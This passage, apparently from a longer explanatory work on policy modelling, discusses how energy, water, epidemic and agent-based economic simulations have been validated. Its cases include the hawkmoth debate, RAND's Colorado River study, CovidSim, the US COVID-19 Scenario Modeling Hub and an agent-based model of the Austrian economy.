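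Some tests that modellers call validation involve no real energy system. The 2020 paper mentions that the developers of OSeMOSYS and Temoa checked their models on UTOPIA, an invented energy system supplied with an older model. Comparing results on UTOPIA helps find coding mistakes, but it is closer to verification than to validation.

### Using a model to explain instead of to predict

Elder and colleagues respond to this record by proposing to stop using the projections as evidence. Their example is a policy that protects investors in wind farms from some of their risk. Suppose adding the policy to a model increases the onshore wind capacity it projects by 20 to 50 percent. Elder and colleagues would draw only a *diagnostic* conclusion, that lower risk reduces the interest rates investors pay and so makes wind farms cheaper to build. They would not conclude that the policy will increase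 wind capacity by 20 to 50 percent, or that governments should adopt it. A reader can check the diagnostic explanation with banks and developers without trusting the model.

A model can also reveal mechanisms that few people would have thought of. In one example, a nuclear plant with a heat store and an oversized turbine stores its heat at midday, when solar power is cheap, and sells more electricity when demand is high, so the power system needs fewer batteries. Before publishing such an explanation, the modeller should try to disprove it by looking for bugs, changing the assumptions and modelling the system in another way.

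Elder and colleagues still want governments to use these models, because few other tools can represent how investment, operation and policy affect one another across a whole energy system. Global energy investment exceeds $3 trillion a year, and those investment decisions will have to be made even if no reliable forecast is available.

Their argument works well against treating one central projection as the likely future. If 20 uncertain inputs can each be low, central or high, only one of about 3.5 billion combinations has the central value throughout. But planners can usually infer only the direction of an effect from its mechanism, not its size. A ministry with money for either wind guarantees or a stronger grid needs numerical estimates to judge which would achieve more. Elder and colleagues accept that their principles are idealistic and that decision-makers often need a quick recommendation.

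The way a model frames a problem can also determine part of the answer. Erica Thompson, who studies how people use models in decisions, points out that *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy and the climate, include assumed costs for carbon capture technology that does not exist yet but none for encouraging people to change their behaviour, so behaviour change can't compete as an option. These models also tend to make the unregulated path the cheapest, because they add climate policy as an extra constraint, and an extra constraint can never lower the minimum cost. That path is cheapest only for those who buy and sell energy, since the calculation leaves out other costs to society.

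### Two nearly identical equations

Better cost data would not remove another possible problem with long-range forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a slight structural error in a nonlinear model makes its probabilities unsafe to act on. Their example is a pond of fish that reproduce every week. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u = r(1 − r). The forecaster uses a well-known equation called the logistic map, while the true equation, after some simplification, has slightly different terms:

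model: next week's r = 4u

truth: next week's r = 3.92u + 0.32u²

From the same starting point, the two results differ by at most 0.005 after one week. The table shows both starting from r = 0.2.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.822 | 0.971 | 0.402 |
| Truth | 0.635 | 0.925 | 0.790 | 0.896 | 0.931 |

By week 8 the model predicts that the pond is 40 percent full, but it is actually 93 percent full. The logistic map roughly doubles a small difference in a typical week, so the error grows much as it does in the error-growth bound for rollouts.

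Forecasters usually deal with such growth by running the model many times from slightly different starting states and reporting the results as probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting points. The model's probabilities overlapped fairly well with the true ones after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. When they repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points, the model's eight-week probabilities were about right in only a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were roughly as bad as in the first test.

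Even the four-week forecasts were risky to act on. The researchers simulated a casino that used them to set odds on the number of fish. The gamblers knew no more than the casino did, and each bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose stated probabilities fell within a certain range. The casino started with £1 million and went bankrupt within about 40 rounds in all 2,048 repetitions.

Thompson named this problem the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting state ruins a forecast. Frigg and colleagues think anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should bear the burden of proof. They rely on theorems about *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if its overall pattern of behaviour survives any small enough change to its equations.

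Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that these theorems don't support such a general conclusion. A system lacks structural stability if even one nearby equation produces a different pattern, and the definition doesn't specify the size of the forecast errors. The solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very well. The usual definition doesn't even apply to the logistic map, because it requires every state to have exactly one predecessor, and a pond at 0.84 could have been at either 0.3 or 0.7 the week before.

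They also reject the one-week difference of 0.005 as a measure of how close the equations are. Adding a small enough amount of any other bounded equation to the model keeps the one-week difference small. Some of these additions ruin the forecast, while others hardly affect it. The fish example therefore gives no reason to think that climate scientists' mistakes are the kind that ruin forecasts.

Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that they have plausibility arguments but no proof that the effect is general. In their example, the two sets of probabilities become similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both approach the pond's long-run pattern. They warn that this won't happen in every system. Where it does, a model could be wrong about a particular week and still be right about the average over many years, which is closer to what climate projections are for.

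Nabergall and colleagues accept that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit New York, the European weather model predicted the landfall accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They also accept that today's best climate models are unsuitable for some projections, especially regional ones, but attribute this to known gaps in the models. They think scientists have to judge each model and each use on the evidence.

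The fish example shows that a model can be nearly right over one step and still give poor probabilities later, but not that most nonlinear models fail this way. It is a poor reason to ignore climate models. Judging models case by case is also sensible, but it works best for weather, where forecasters can check their predictions every day. For a plan that runs to 2060, most of the evidence needed for that judgment does not exist yet.

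### Planning without a trusted forecast

*Robust decision making* is a method developed at RAND for finding a plan that works acceptably in a wide range of futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. Suppose a town's river may stay wet or turn dry. The town could build a desalination plant now for 50, or build none and lose 200 if the river turns dry. It could also build the plant only if the reservoir falls below a set level, which would cost an extra 20 in a dry future because of shortages during construction.

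| Plan | Cost if wet | Cost if dry | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Build now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Build if the reservoir falls | 0 | 70 | 20 |

*Regret* is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the same future. The plan with the trigger has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost unless the chance of a dry river is above 71 percent, so people who disagree about that chance can still agree on the plan. But these advantages depend on building the plant quickly. If the early shortages cost 150 instead of 20, waiting for the trigger would be no better than doing nothing.

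RAND divides the method into five steps: framing the decision, testing plans against many possible futures, finding where the plans fail, weighing the trade-offs, and adding new futures and plans before repeating the process.

### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. A 1922 agreement divided 15 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres) of water a year equally between the upper and lower states, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, began a study of the river's next 50 years. They used robust decision making for much of the analysis (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013, *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*).

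The planners first decided what would count as failure. For the lower states, failure meant the surface of Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. For the upper states, it meant sending an average of less than 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over ten years.

They then combined almost 2,000 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, to make 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from historical records, evidence about the distant past, and climate models. The bureau's simulator calculated the state of the river and 12 reservoirs for every month from 2012 to 2060.

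Next, an algorithm searched for conditions that the failures had in common. Under existing management, the lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions are easier to discuss than a forecast because people can agree that they are worth preparing for without agreeing on their probability, particularly since they had already occurred in the historical record.

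The planners put together four packages of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. One focused on reliable supply and one on the environment. A third combined the two, and a fourth contained only the measures they shared. In each rollout, a simulated manager checked the two main lakes and the previous five years' flow once a year, and started the next measure on the list if they had fallen below set levels. In futures with declining flow, the reliability package and the combined package led to the fewest years with Lake Mead critically low, and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. The states could use the simulation to compare the packages, but they had to decide for themselves how much the extra protection was worth.

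Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, tested different triggers in a 2015 follow-up. Acting earlier prevented more failures but could cost more. Plans without triggers had the worst regrets, because keeping the current system failed in dry futures and carrying out every measure wasted money in wet ones.

Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs would change as new data arrived. In one example, the planner starts in 2012 by giving a severe decline a 25 percent chance. The flow stays near its historical average until 2020 and then falls severely. By 2040 the planner is sure that the river is declining, but not whether the decline is moderate or severe. In one of Bloom's illustrative plans, however, the region has to decide in 2030 whether to raise its new supplies and savings from 2.1 million acre-feet a year to more than 3.6 million over the next decade. A plan with triggers can therefore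 still require a decision before the evidence is clear. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline was around 30 percent, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes such as water markets or new technology.

### Thousands of futures from one model

The 23,508 futures varied in river flow, water demand and operating rules, which makes them a good test for scenario error. But they all came from the same simulator, so they all shared any structural error in it. For example, if farmers respond to shortages by pumping groundwater that would otherwise have reached the river, and the simulator leaves this out, every simulated future would have too much water in the river.

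The share of futures in which a plan fails is not a probability either. If the analysts add 5,000 dry sequences, the plan will fail in a larger share of futures, even though the river hasn't changed. A presentation to CWEMF (2024), a forum for water modellers in California, describes a typical test, in which a plan passes only if Lake Powell, the river's other main reservoir, stays above 3,500 feet in every year of a 30-year rollout. The analysts sample a broad range of flows without saying in advance how likely each one is. That avoids false precision, but somebody still has to decide which flows are plausible enough to include.

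AI could make the search for failures much more thorough, since a program can look for futures in which a plan fails instead of waiting for a random sample to include them. But it could find only failures that the simulator can produce. Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, use machine learning to find the best policy in a simple simulated society that harvests a resource, and to test whether the answer depends on the assumed conditions, but they warn against basing policy on a single model or set of simulations. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, advise using the best available estimate of what will happen in the real world, even where it differs from what is optimal in the model.

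There is little evidence on whether robust plans turn out better than conventional ones. The Colorado study did identify the right danger. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the river's flow since 2000 has been about 20 percent below its 20th-century level, and that Lake Mead and Lake Powell both fell to record lows in August 2026. The region had gone ahead with some of the low-regret measures, but the states' negotiations over future rules stalled for years, according to *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (Cohen, 2026). The record lows don't prove that the method failed, because nobody knows how low the lakes would be if the states had planned conventionally or had carried out a full package of measures.

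The Bureau of Reclamation still uses this method. For its latest study, it ran each set of operating rules through 400 flow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), the group behind the modelling software. The Bureau's *Executive Summary* concludes that in critically dry futures, even large and unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs. In August the Interior Department (2026) issued operating rules for two years, 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework. This lets the government replan when it has new data, but a city deciding whether to build a desalination plant would probably want to know the rules further ahead.

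Researchers could test the method more fairly by feeding the actual flows since 2012 into the simulator and comparing a plan with triggers to one based on a single forecast from that time, much as Amazon replayed past demand with different orders. This is possible because the water flowing into the reservoirs hardly depends on how anyone operates them. The test would still cover only one river during one long drought.

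## Epidemic simulations during COVID-19

Epidemic modellers find out much sooner than energy or water planners whether they were right. A team that projected hospital admissions in the spring of 2021 could compare its figures with actual admissions by the summer. During COVID-19, governments also used simulations to choose between plans, sometimes within days. There is far more evidence on how well the simulations predicted events than on how well they compared plans.

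### How CovidSim worked

CovidSim is an agent-based model that researchers at Imperial College London adapted from an earlier simulator of pandemic influenza. It distributes simulated people across Great Britain or the United States according to real population density. Their ages and households are based on census data, and where they study or work is based on data about class sizes, workplaces and commuting. An infectious person can infect others at home, at school, at work or in the wider community, where people are more likely to meet if they live near each other. About a third of the simulated infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

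The modellers assumed that symptoms appear after 5.1 days on average, that 4.4 percent of infected people need hospital care, and that 0.9 percent die. They set the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, at 2.4 and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. A small error in R₀ soon causes a large error in projected infections, because early in an uncontrolled epidemic each round of infections is R₀ times as large as the last. With 6.5 days between rounds, as in CovidSim, raising R₀ by 8 percent, from 2.4 to 2.6, more than doubles the number of new infections after about two months.

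CovidSim represents a plan as changes in how often people meet. General social distancing cuts contacts in the community by 75 percent and at work by 25 percent, but raises contacts at home by 25 percent. The modellers assumed that half of households would obey a request to quarantine when a member falls ill. They chose these figures in advance, so the simulated people do not become more careful when deaths rise or less careful when they tire of staying at home.

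### The report of March 2020

The Imperial team published its results on 16 March 2020 as *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The simulator projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything differently. The best package for slowing the epidemic combined isolating cases, quarantining their households and social distancing for people over 70. In the simulations, it halved deaths and cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds, but that peak was still eight times what hospitals could handle. The report therefore recommended *suppression*, which means reducing contacts until each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and keeping them low until a vaccine arrived.

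The team had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, partly because it had doubled its estimate of the need for intensive care after seeing data from Italy and Britain. The report helped persuade the British government to suppress the epidemic rather than let immunity build up in the population.

### How uncertain inputs affected the projections

In 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a test of how much CovidSim's results depend on its inputs. They counted 940 inputs, many of which play no part in a COVID-19 simulation. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they examined 60, and they kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each one a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value within it as equally likely.

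Testing every combination of just two values per input would take 524,288 runs. The researchers instead used a method that tries more values of an input only if the results are sensitive to it, and needed 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, general social distancing, and the closure of schools and universities. In the first, R₀ was 2.4, and distancing and closures began when weekly intensive-care cases passed 60 and paused when they fell below 15. In the second, R₀ was 2.6 and the thresholds were 400 and 300.

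To compare the uncertainty going in with the uncertainty coming out, the researchers used the *coefficient of variation*, which is a quantity's standard deviation σ divided by its mean μ. An input with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 2 days has a coefficient of 0.2. The amplification ratio is then

ratio = average σ/μ of the outputs / average σ/μ of the inputs

The inputs averaged 0.195 in both scenarios. Projected deaths averaged 0.61 in the first and 0.39 in the second, or about 3 and 2 times the input average.

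A ratio of 3 is less alarming than it may sound, because a model that only multiplied nine independent inputs together, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.195, would have a ratio slightly above 3. The ratio also depends on which inputs the researchers include, since adding a very uncertain input that has no effect would lower it. The spread of the results is more informative for a planner. The average projection in the first scenario was almost double the 8,700 deaths in *Report 9*, and some unlikely but possible outcomes were five to six times as high. In the second scenario, a single run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached the same toll in under 200 days.

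*Sobol indices* divide this spread among the inputs. For input i, the index is

Sᵢ = variance of the average result as input i changes / total variance of the result

where the average is over all values of the other inputs. Suppose deaths in thousands equal 30a + 10b, and a and b are independent with a variance of 1. The total variance is 900 + 100 = 1,000, so the index is 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. Learning the true value of a would remove 90 percent of the variance. In a more complicated model the indices usually add up to less than 1, because some of the variance comes from combinations. A delay in isolating cases, for example, may matter more when social distancing is weak.

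Three of CovidSim's inputs accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variance in the first scenario and 67 percent in the second. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the start. The others were how far social distancing reduced contacts and how long case isolation took to begin. In these scenarios, better data on people's behavior would have narrowed the projections more than better data on most of the biology.

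Even the widened ranges did not include the number of deaths Britain recorded. The first scenario's projections were clearly too low. The second's were closer, but its epidemic also took off too slowly, probably because the virus had been spreading in Britain for longer than the modellers assumed. The ranges accounted for only part of the parameter error and for no other kind, because varying the 19 inputs could not correct a wrong R₀, a wrong starting state or a missing mechanism.

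CovidSim did better at verification. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files needed to reproduce the report's main tables, which received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else reruns the computations. This check is useful, but rerunning the computations also reproduces any structural error in the model.

### Comparing plans with the wrong totals

The researchers who tested CovidSim also defended *Report 9* on the grounds that it had not claimed to match the death count of the coming months. Its main message was that countries would need to combine several measures, and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

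That message depends on how the plans compare, and in the report's results the order of the suppression plans stays the same even when the totals change greatly. The table gives simulated deaths in Great Britain over two years under three suppression plans. The trigger is the number of weekly intensive-care cases at which distancing and closures begin.

| R₀ and trigger | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | Isolation, distancing and school closure | All four measures |
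| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, trigger 60 | 47,000 | 6,400 | 5,600 |
| 2.4, trigger 60 | 85,000 | 12,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.4, trigger 400 | 98,000 | 53,000 | 39,000 |
| 2.6, trigger 400 | 120,000 | 71,000 | 48,000 |

Deaths under the strictest plan vary almost ninefold, but the plans rank in the same order in every row and in the other 16 combinations the team tried. An error in R₀ raises or lowers all three totals together, much as unexpected growth in the bus town added riders under either fare.

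The order is less stable for measures that last only three months. For example, when the package of isolation, quarantine and distancing for the over-70s starts at the lowest trigger, adding school closure raises the reduction in peak intensive-care demand from 67 to 69 percent if R₀ is 2.4, but lowers it from 69 to 48 percent if R₀ is 2.2. It increases total deaths in both cases, probably because a stricter package leaves fewer people immune, so a larger second wave follows when it ends. Most of the comparisons support Ferguson and colleagues' statement that the relative effectiveness of the measures was insensitive to R₀ in this range, but this one does not.

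Later work has not settled the matter. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* used a model to simulate the epidemics of 74 countries as if schools had stayed open. Its central estimates of the effect of closures ranged from 73 percent fewer deaths in Thailand to 7 percent more in the United Kingdom. Nobody can check the simulated death tolls against real data, because those epidemics did not happen.

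"Do nothing" is the plan whose total I would trust least, and it is the one that made the headlines.

The projection of 510,000 deaths was based on the assumption that people would carry on as normal while hospitals overflowed, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. Frightened people stay at home without an order. Ignoring this overstates the number of lives a lockdown saves, because voluntary caution would save many more lives in an uncontrolled epidemic than in one that a lockdown had already reduced. Suppose a simulator projects 500 deaths in a town without a lockdown and 50 with one, but caution would in fact have kept the first figure to 200. The lockdown would then save 150 lives rather than 450. A government that counts only deaths would still choose the lockdown, but one that also weighs lost schooling and income might not.

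*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different simulators rank plans similarly. In 2020, 16 groups used 17 models to project the effects of reopening workplaces in a typical US county of 100,000 people. They compared keeping workplaces closed for six months, reopening when cases fell to 5 percent of their peak, reopening two weeks after the peak, and reopening immediately. The projected number of infections varied widely between models, but the ranking of the plans was mostly the same. In the combined projection, staying closed led to about 8,500 infections and reopening immediately led to about 48,100.

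The researchers had not expected the models to agree so closely. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that all treat workplaces as places where infection spreads will tend to favour closing them. Only one of the four plans, the closed plan, could be compared with what happened. In 84 counties of similar size that kept restrictions in place, the median number of deaths was 48; the projection was 73. That is a fair result, but it does not show how many people would have died if those counties had reopened.

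The exercise also revealed a simpler source of error, inconsistent definitions. In the first round, the teams counted the days of closure from different dates, so their figures for the same plan varied greatly. The differences disappeared after the teams discussed the definition and agreed on one. A planner comparing the first-round results would have wrongly concluded that the teams disagreed about the epidemic.

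*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* reports similar agreement on rankings among models of Ebola and of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. But *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, points out that planners are often also unsure how well each measure will work in practice. That uncertainty differs from plan to plan, so it can change the ranking.

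### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

The fullest test of "what if" projections comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020. In each round, its organisers and public health officials agreed on four scenarios, usually by combining two possibilities for each of two factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

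Such a projection is hard to score because its assumptions may turn out to be wrong. If a team projects 5,000 admissions assuming that 80 percent of people get vaccinated, and only 60 percent do, comparing the projected and actual totals doesn't show whether the model is good. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) therefore checked the assumptions first. They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated came to dominate nationally, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the other weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants, so most of the remaining error should come from the models.

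Unanticipated variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Teams needed about five weeks to turn scenarios into published results, so part of a projection's useful life had passed before anyone could read it. Omicron arrived so quickly that the hub cancelled one round. Later rounds included hypothetical new variants, and Howerton and colleagues counted those rounds' assumptions as valid throughout. But they had no data on how well the later variants escaped immunity, so they could not test those assumptions.

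Even when the assumptions were about right, the models' ranges were too narrow. A 95 percent range should contain 95 percent of outcomes. For weekly cases, the share it actually contained, called *interval coverage*, was about 40 percent for the median single model and 79 percent for the hub's combined projection, or *ensemble*. The figures for admissions and deaths were similar.

The accuracy of the projections also varied greatly between waves. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios included a realistic estimate of how fast the Delta variant spreads, but the projections still got the size and timing of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed and that people had become less cautious after a quiet early summer. The projections of the first Omicron wave were much better. Modellers already had data on the variant from South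 Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable during the three months the projections covered.

The ensemble was more accurate than assuming that numbers would stay the same, with an error score 39 percent lower for admissions and 58 percent lower for deaths. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, as expected, because those could use newer data. Its most serious weakness was in predicting increases. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, its central projection showed a rise only 24 percent of the time.

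### Why pooling helped

These comparisons measure error with the *weighted interval score*, where lower is better. For a 95 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range of 100 to 200 admissions scores 100 if the outcome is 150, and 500 if the outcome is 210. A range of 80 to 230 scores 150 in both cases. Narrowing a range therefore improves a team's score a little if the outcome still falls inside, but can worsen it a lot if the outcome falls outside. The full score combines 11 such ranges with the error of the central projection.

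The hub combined models by averaging their probabilities, a method called the *linear opinion pool*. Suppose one model gives a range of 90 to 110 admissions and another gives 190 to 210. The pooled projection gives even odds to an outcome near 100 and one near 200, and its range runs from about 90 to 210. Averaging the ends of the ranges would produce 140 to 160, a range to which both models assign very little probability. From the fourth round onwards, the hub also dropped the highest and lowest probabilities at each point, so that one extreme model could not stretch the range too far.

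The pooled forecast is wider because it includes the disagreement between models. Each team had allowed for uncertainty within its own model, but much less for the possibility that another team's model was right. The ensemble ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, more consistently than any single model. Its coverage still fell short of 95 percent, because a pool can't cover an outcome to which all its members assign almost no probability. Ensembles in reinforcement learning have the same limitation.

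Giving more weight to models with a good record improves a combined forecast only if those models stay accurate. According to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026), weighting did well for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, where the models' accuracy was stable. Weighted forecasts were less accurate for cases, where a model that was good one week might be poor the next.

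Pooling projections has since become routine. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that nearly two dozen modelling hubs now use, including those serving the US and European disease control agencies. Common formats make it easier to combine projections and score them afterwards, but they don't make epidemics easier to predict. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected between 31 percent fewer and 55 percent more admissions than in the previous year, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but missed COVID-19's several separate waves.

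### What the hub could not test

The hub's first four rounds included assumptions about distancing, masks and other behavioural measures. Howerton and colleagues did not score these assumptions because they could not find data detailed enough to show how far people complied or how well the measures worked. This is a serious gap, since compliance was among the inputs that mattered most in CovidSim.

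They did not assess the differences between scenarios either. As with the bus fares, an accurate projection for the plan a government chose is little evidence that the projection for the plan it rejected was accurate. Yet officials relied on comparisons between scenarios. Two of the hub's rounds informed the decision to recommend new boosters to a wide range of ages in September 2022. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* estimated how much illness different vaccine recommendations would prevent, and the hub published it before that year's decision.

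Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, nevertheless argue that epidemic models are poor at forecasting but excel at comparing scenarios. Models are better suited to comparing scenarios than a curve fitted to past cases, which doesn't include any public health measures that could be varied. But the hub's record doesn't show whether their comparisons are accurate.

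Brouwer and colleagues also give an example of why case counts alone can't establish how many people have been infected. If a county reports 1,000 cases, perhaps 10,000 people caught the virus and one in ten got a positive test, or perhaps 20,000 did and one in twenty got one. Both possibilities fit the reports equally well, but in the second, more people are already immune and the epidemic may fade sooner. Blood tests for antibodies could show which is right. Without local data, the researchers' projection of the first six weeks of an outbreak in Michigan had a 95 percent range of 12,000 to 653,000 daily infections.

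Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old projections with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. Like the Bank of England's reruns with actual energy prices, this would be a cleaner test of the models, but it would still test them only under the conditions that occurred. To test the models' estimates of the difference between plans, researchers would need places that adopted different measures for reasons unrelated to the state of their epidemics. Such places are rare because governments usually act when cases are rising.

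### Letting simulated people react

According to *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, most simulations of COVID-19 took people's behaviour from external sources such as mobile phone data or a list of past restrictions. This method can reconstruct a past wave, but it can't show how people will react to a future one because the phone data for it do not exist yet.

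It can be hard to tell from an epidemic model's fit that it leaves out human behaviour. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) reports that one such model matched New York City's first wave reasonably well but failed on the second.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured the resulting errors in 19 US states and the District of Columbia, using deaths from March to July 2020. Their standard model has a constant transmission rate. In one of their alternatives, the rate falls as deaths rise:

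transmission rate = β₀ × e^(−ζ × deaths per day)

β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, and ζ is how strongly people respond to deaths. If ζ is 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission to 61 percent of β₀, and 50 deaths a day reduce it to 8 percent. As deaths fall, people relax and the rate recovers, which produces the slow declines that many states saw.

The models with a response fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The standard model's estimate of R₀ was too low by comparison in all 20, typically by about 1.3, yet it also projected too many infections, typically by 3 percent of the population. Both errors come from assuming a constant transmission rate. That rate averages over the whole wave, so it understates how fast the virus spreads before anyone reacts. And in a model where nobody reacts, an epidemic shrinks only once enough people are immune. Pant and colleagues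 found both errors in artificial data with known true values. They also proved that, in their model, a response of this kind never increases total infections for a given R₀. A government relying on the standard model might do too little at the start and prepare for too many infections later.

In the spring of 2020, rising deaths led people to stay at home and led governments to order them to. In these models, ζ measures the combined effect, so a planner can't use it to predict what would happen if a government lifted the order while people were still afraid. The bus town's records combined the effects of fares and growth in the same way.

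People's response to risk is also hard to estimate early enough for the estimate to be useful. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated artificial epidemics and tried to infer how people in them had responded. With data from only the first wave, their estimates were biased even when the model had the right structure and the disease data were accurate. People's reactions lag behind the risk by about the length of a wave, so the first wave is nearly over before the data show much about those reactions.

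One response is to keep re-estimating the model. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) let compliance with protective measures depend on how risky the disease seems and how burdensome the measures are. They estimate these incentives from hospital data and issue a new forecast each month. In principle, a planner could make compliance less burdensome in such a model, say by adding sick pay, and see how the simulated epidemic changes. But accurate monthly forecasts would not show that the model correctly predicts the effects of such a policy.

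## Agent-based models of whole economies

An epidemic model can represent people's reactions with one extra equation. An economy is harder to model because firms react to customers, customers to employers, and banks to all of them. Agent-based models give each kind of actor its own rules and add up the results. Barbara Bergmann built an early one in 1974 that linked American industries using data on what they bought from each other, and it fitted US statistics from 1967 to 1970. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, agent-based macroeconomics didn't become an active area of research until about 30 years later. Even then, most of the models described a generic economy, so nobody could test them by forecasting a particular country's next year.

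### One simulated quarter

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated Austria with one agent for each of about 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses.

Each quarter starts with two forecasts that everybody shares, one for growth and one for inflation. A simple rule predicts each rate from its own previous value. If both forecasts are 0.5 percent, a bakery that sold 1,000 loaves at €4 last quarter plans to make 1,005 and charge about €4.02.

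To produce more, a bakery may need a loan and another worker. The bank lends only if it has enough capital and the bakery isn't too deep in debt. Firms hire in random order, one at a time, from the people looking for work. Production follows fixed proportions, so a bakery with flour for 900 loaves can make at most 900, even if it hires more bakers.

Households then spend their wages, benefits or dividends. Each buyer picks sellers at random, with better odds for cheap and large ones. A household keeps some of its money if every shop it visits has sold out. At the end of the quarter, the program updates all the accounts, and firms that owe more than they own go bankrupt. GDP is calculated by adding up what all the firms produced and subtracting what they used up, rather than being set directly by an equation.

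### The Austrian forecasting test

Most of the model's numbers come directly from official data, including the census, business registers, tax records and input-output tables for 62 industries. For example, the model sets unemployment benefit at 55 percent of net pay, the legal rate. Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs to forecast up to three years ahead.

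The paper compares the agent-based model with a DSGE model and three statistical models. An autoregression (AR) predicts each series from its own last value. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the last values of several series together, and a vector error-correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships between the series. The table gives each model's root mean squared error for the level of GDP, in percent, calculated from the published results.

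| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

The agent-based model tied with the DSGE and AR models. Its three-year error was about half the VAR's, but even that difference was not statistically significant, probably because a decade contains only three separate three-year periods. The VECM had the smallest GDP error at every horizon shown. The agent-based model clearly beat the VAR on interest rates a year or more ahead. It did much worse than a VAR on the output of the real estate sector, partly because of how statisticians estimate the rent homeowners would pay themselves.

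This is a good result for a first attempt, since earlier models of this kind could not compete at all. But the model may tie with the AR partly because its simulated firms use an AR of their own to forecast growth. Over two or three years, their expectations drive most of the model's growth. If they all expect 0.5 percent growth and nothing constrains them, they produce 0.5 percent more.

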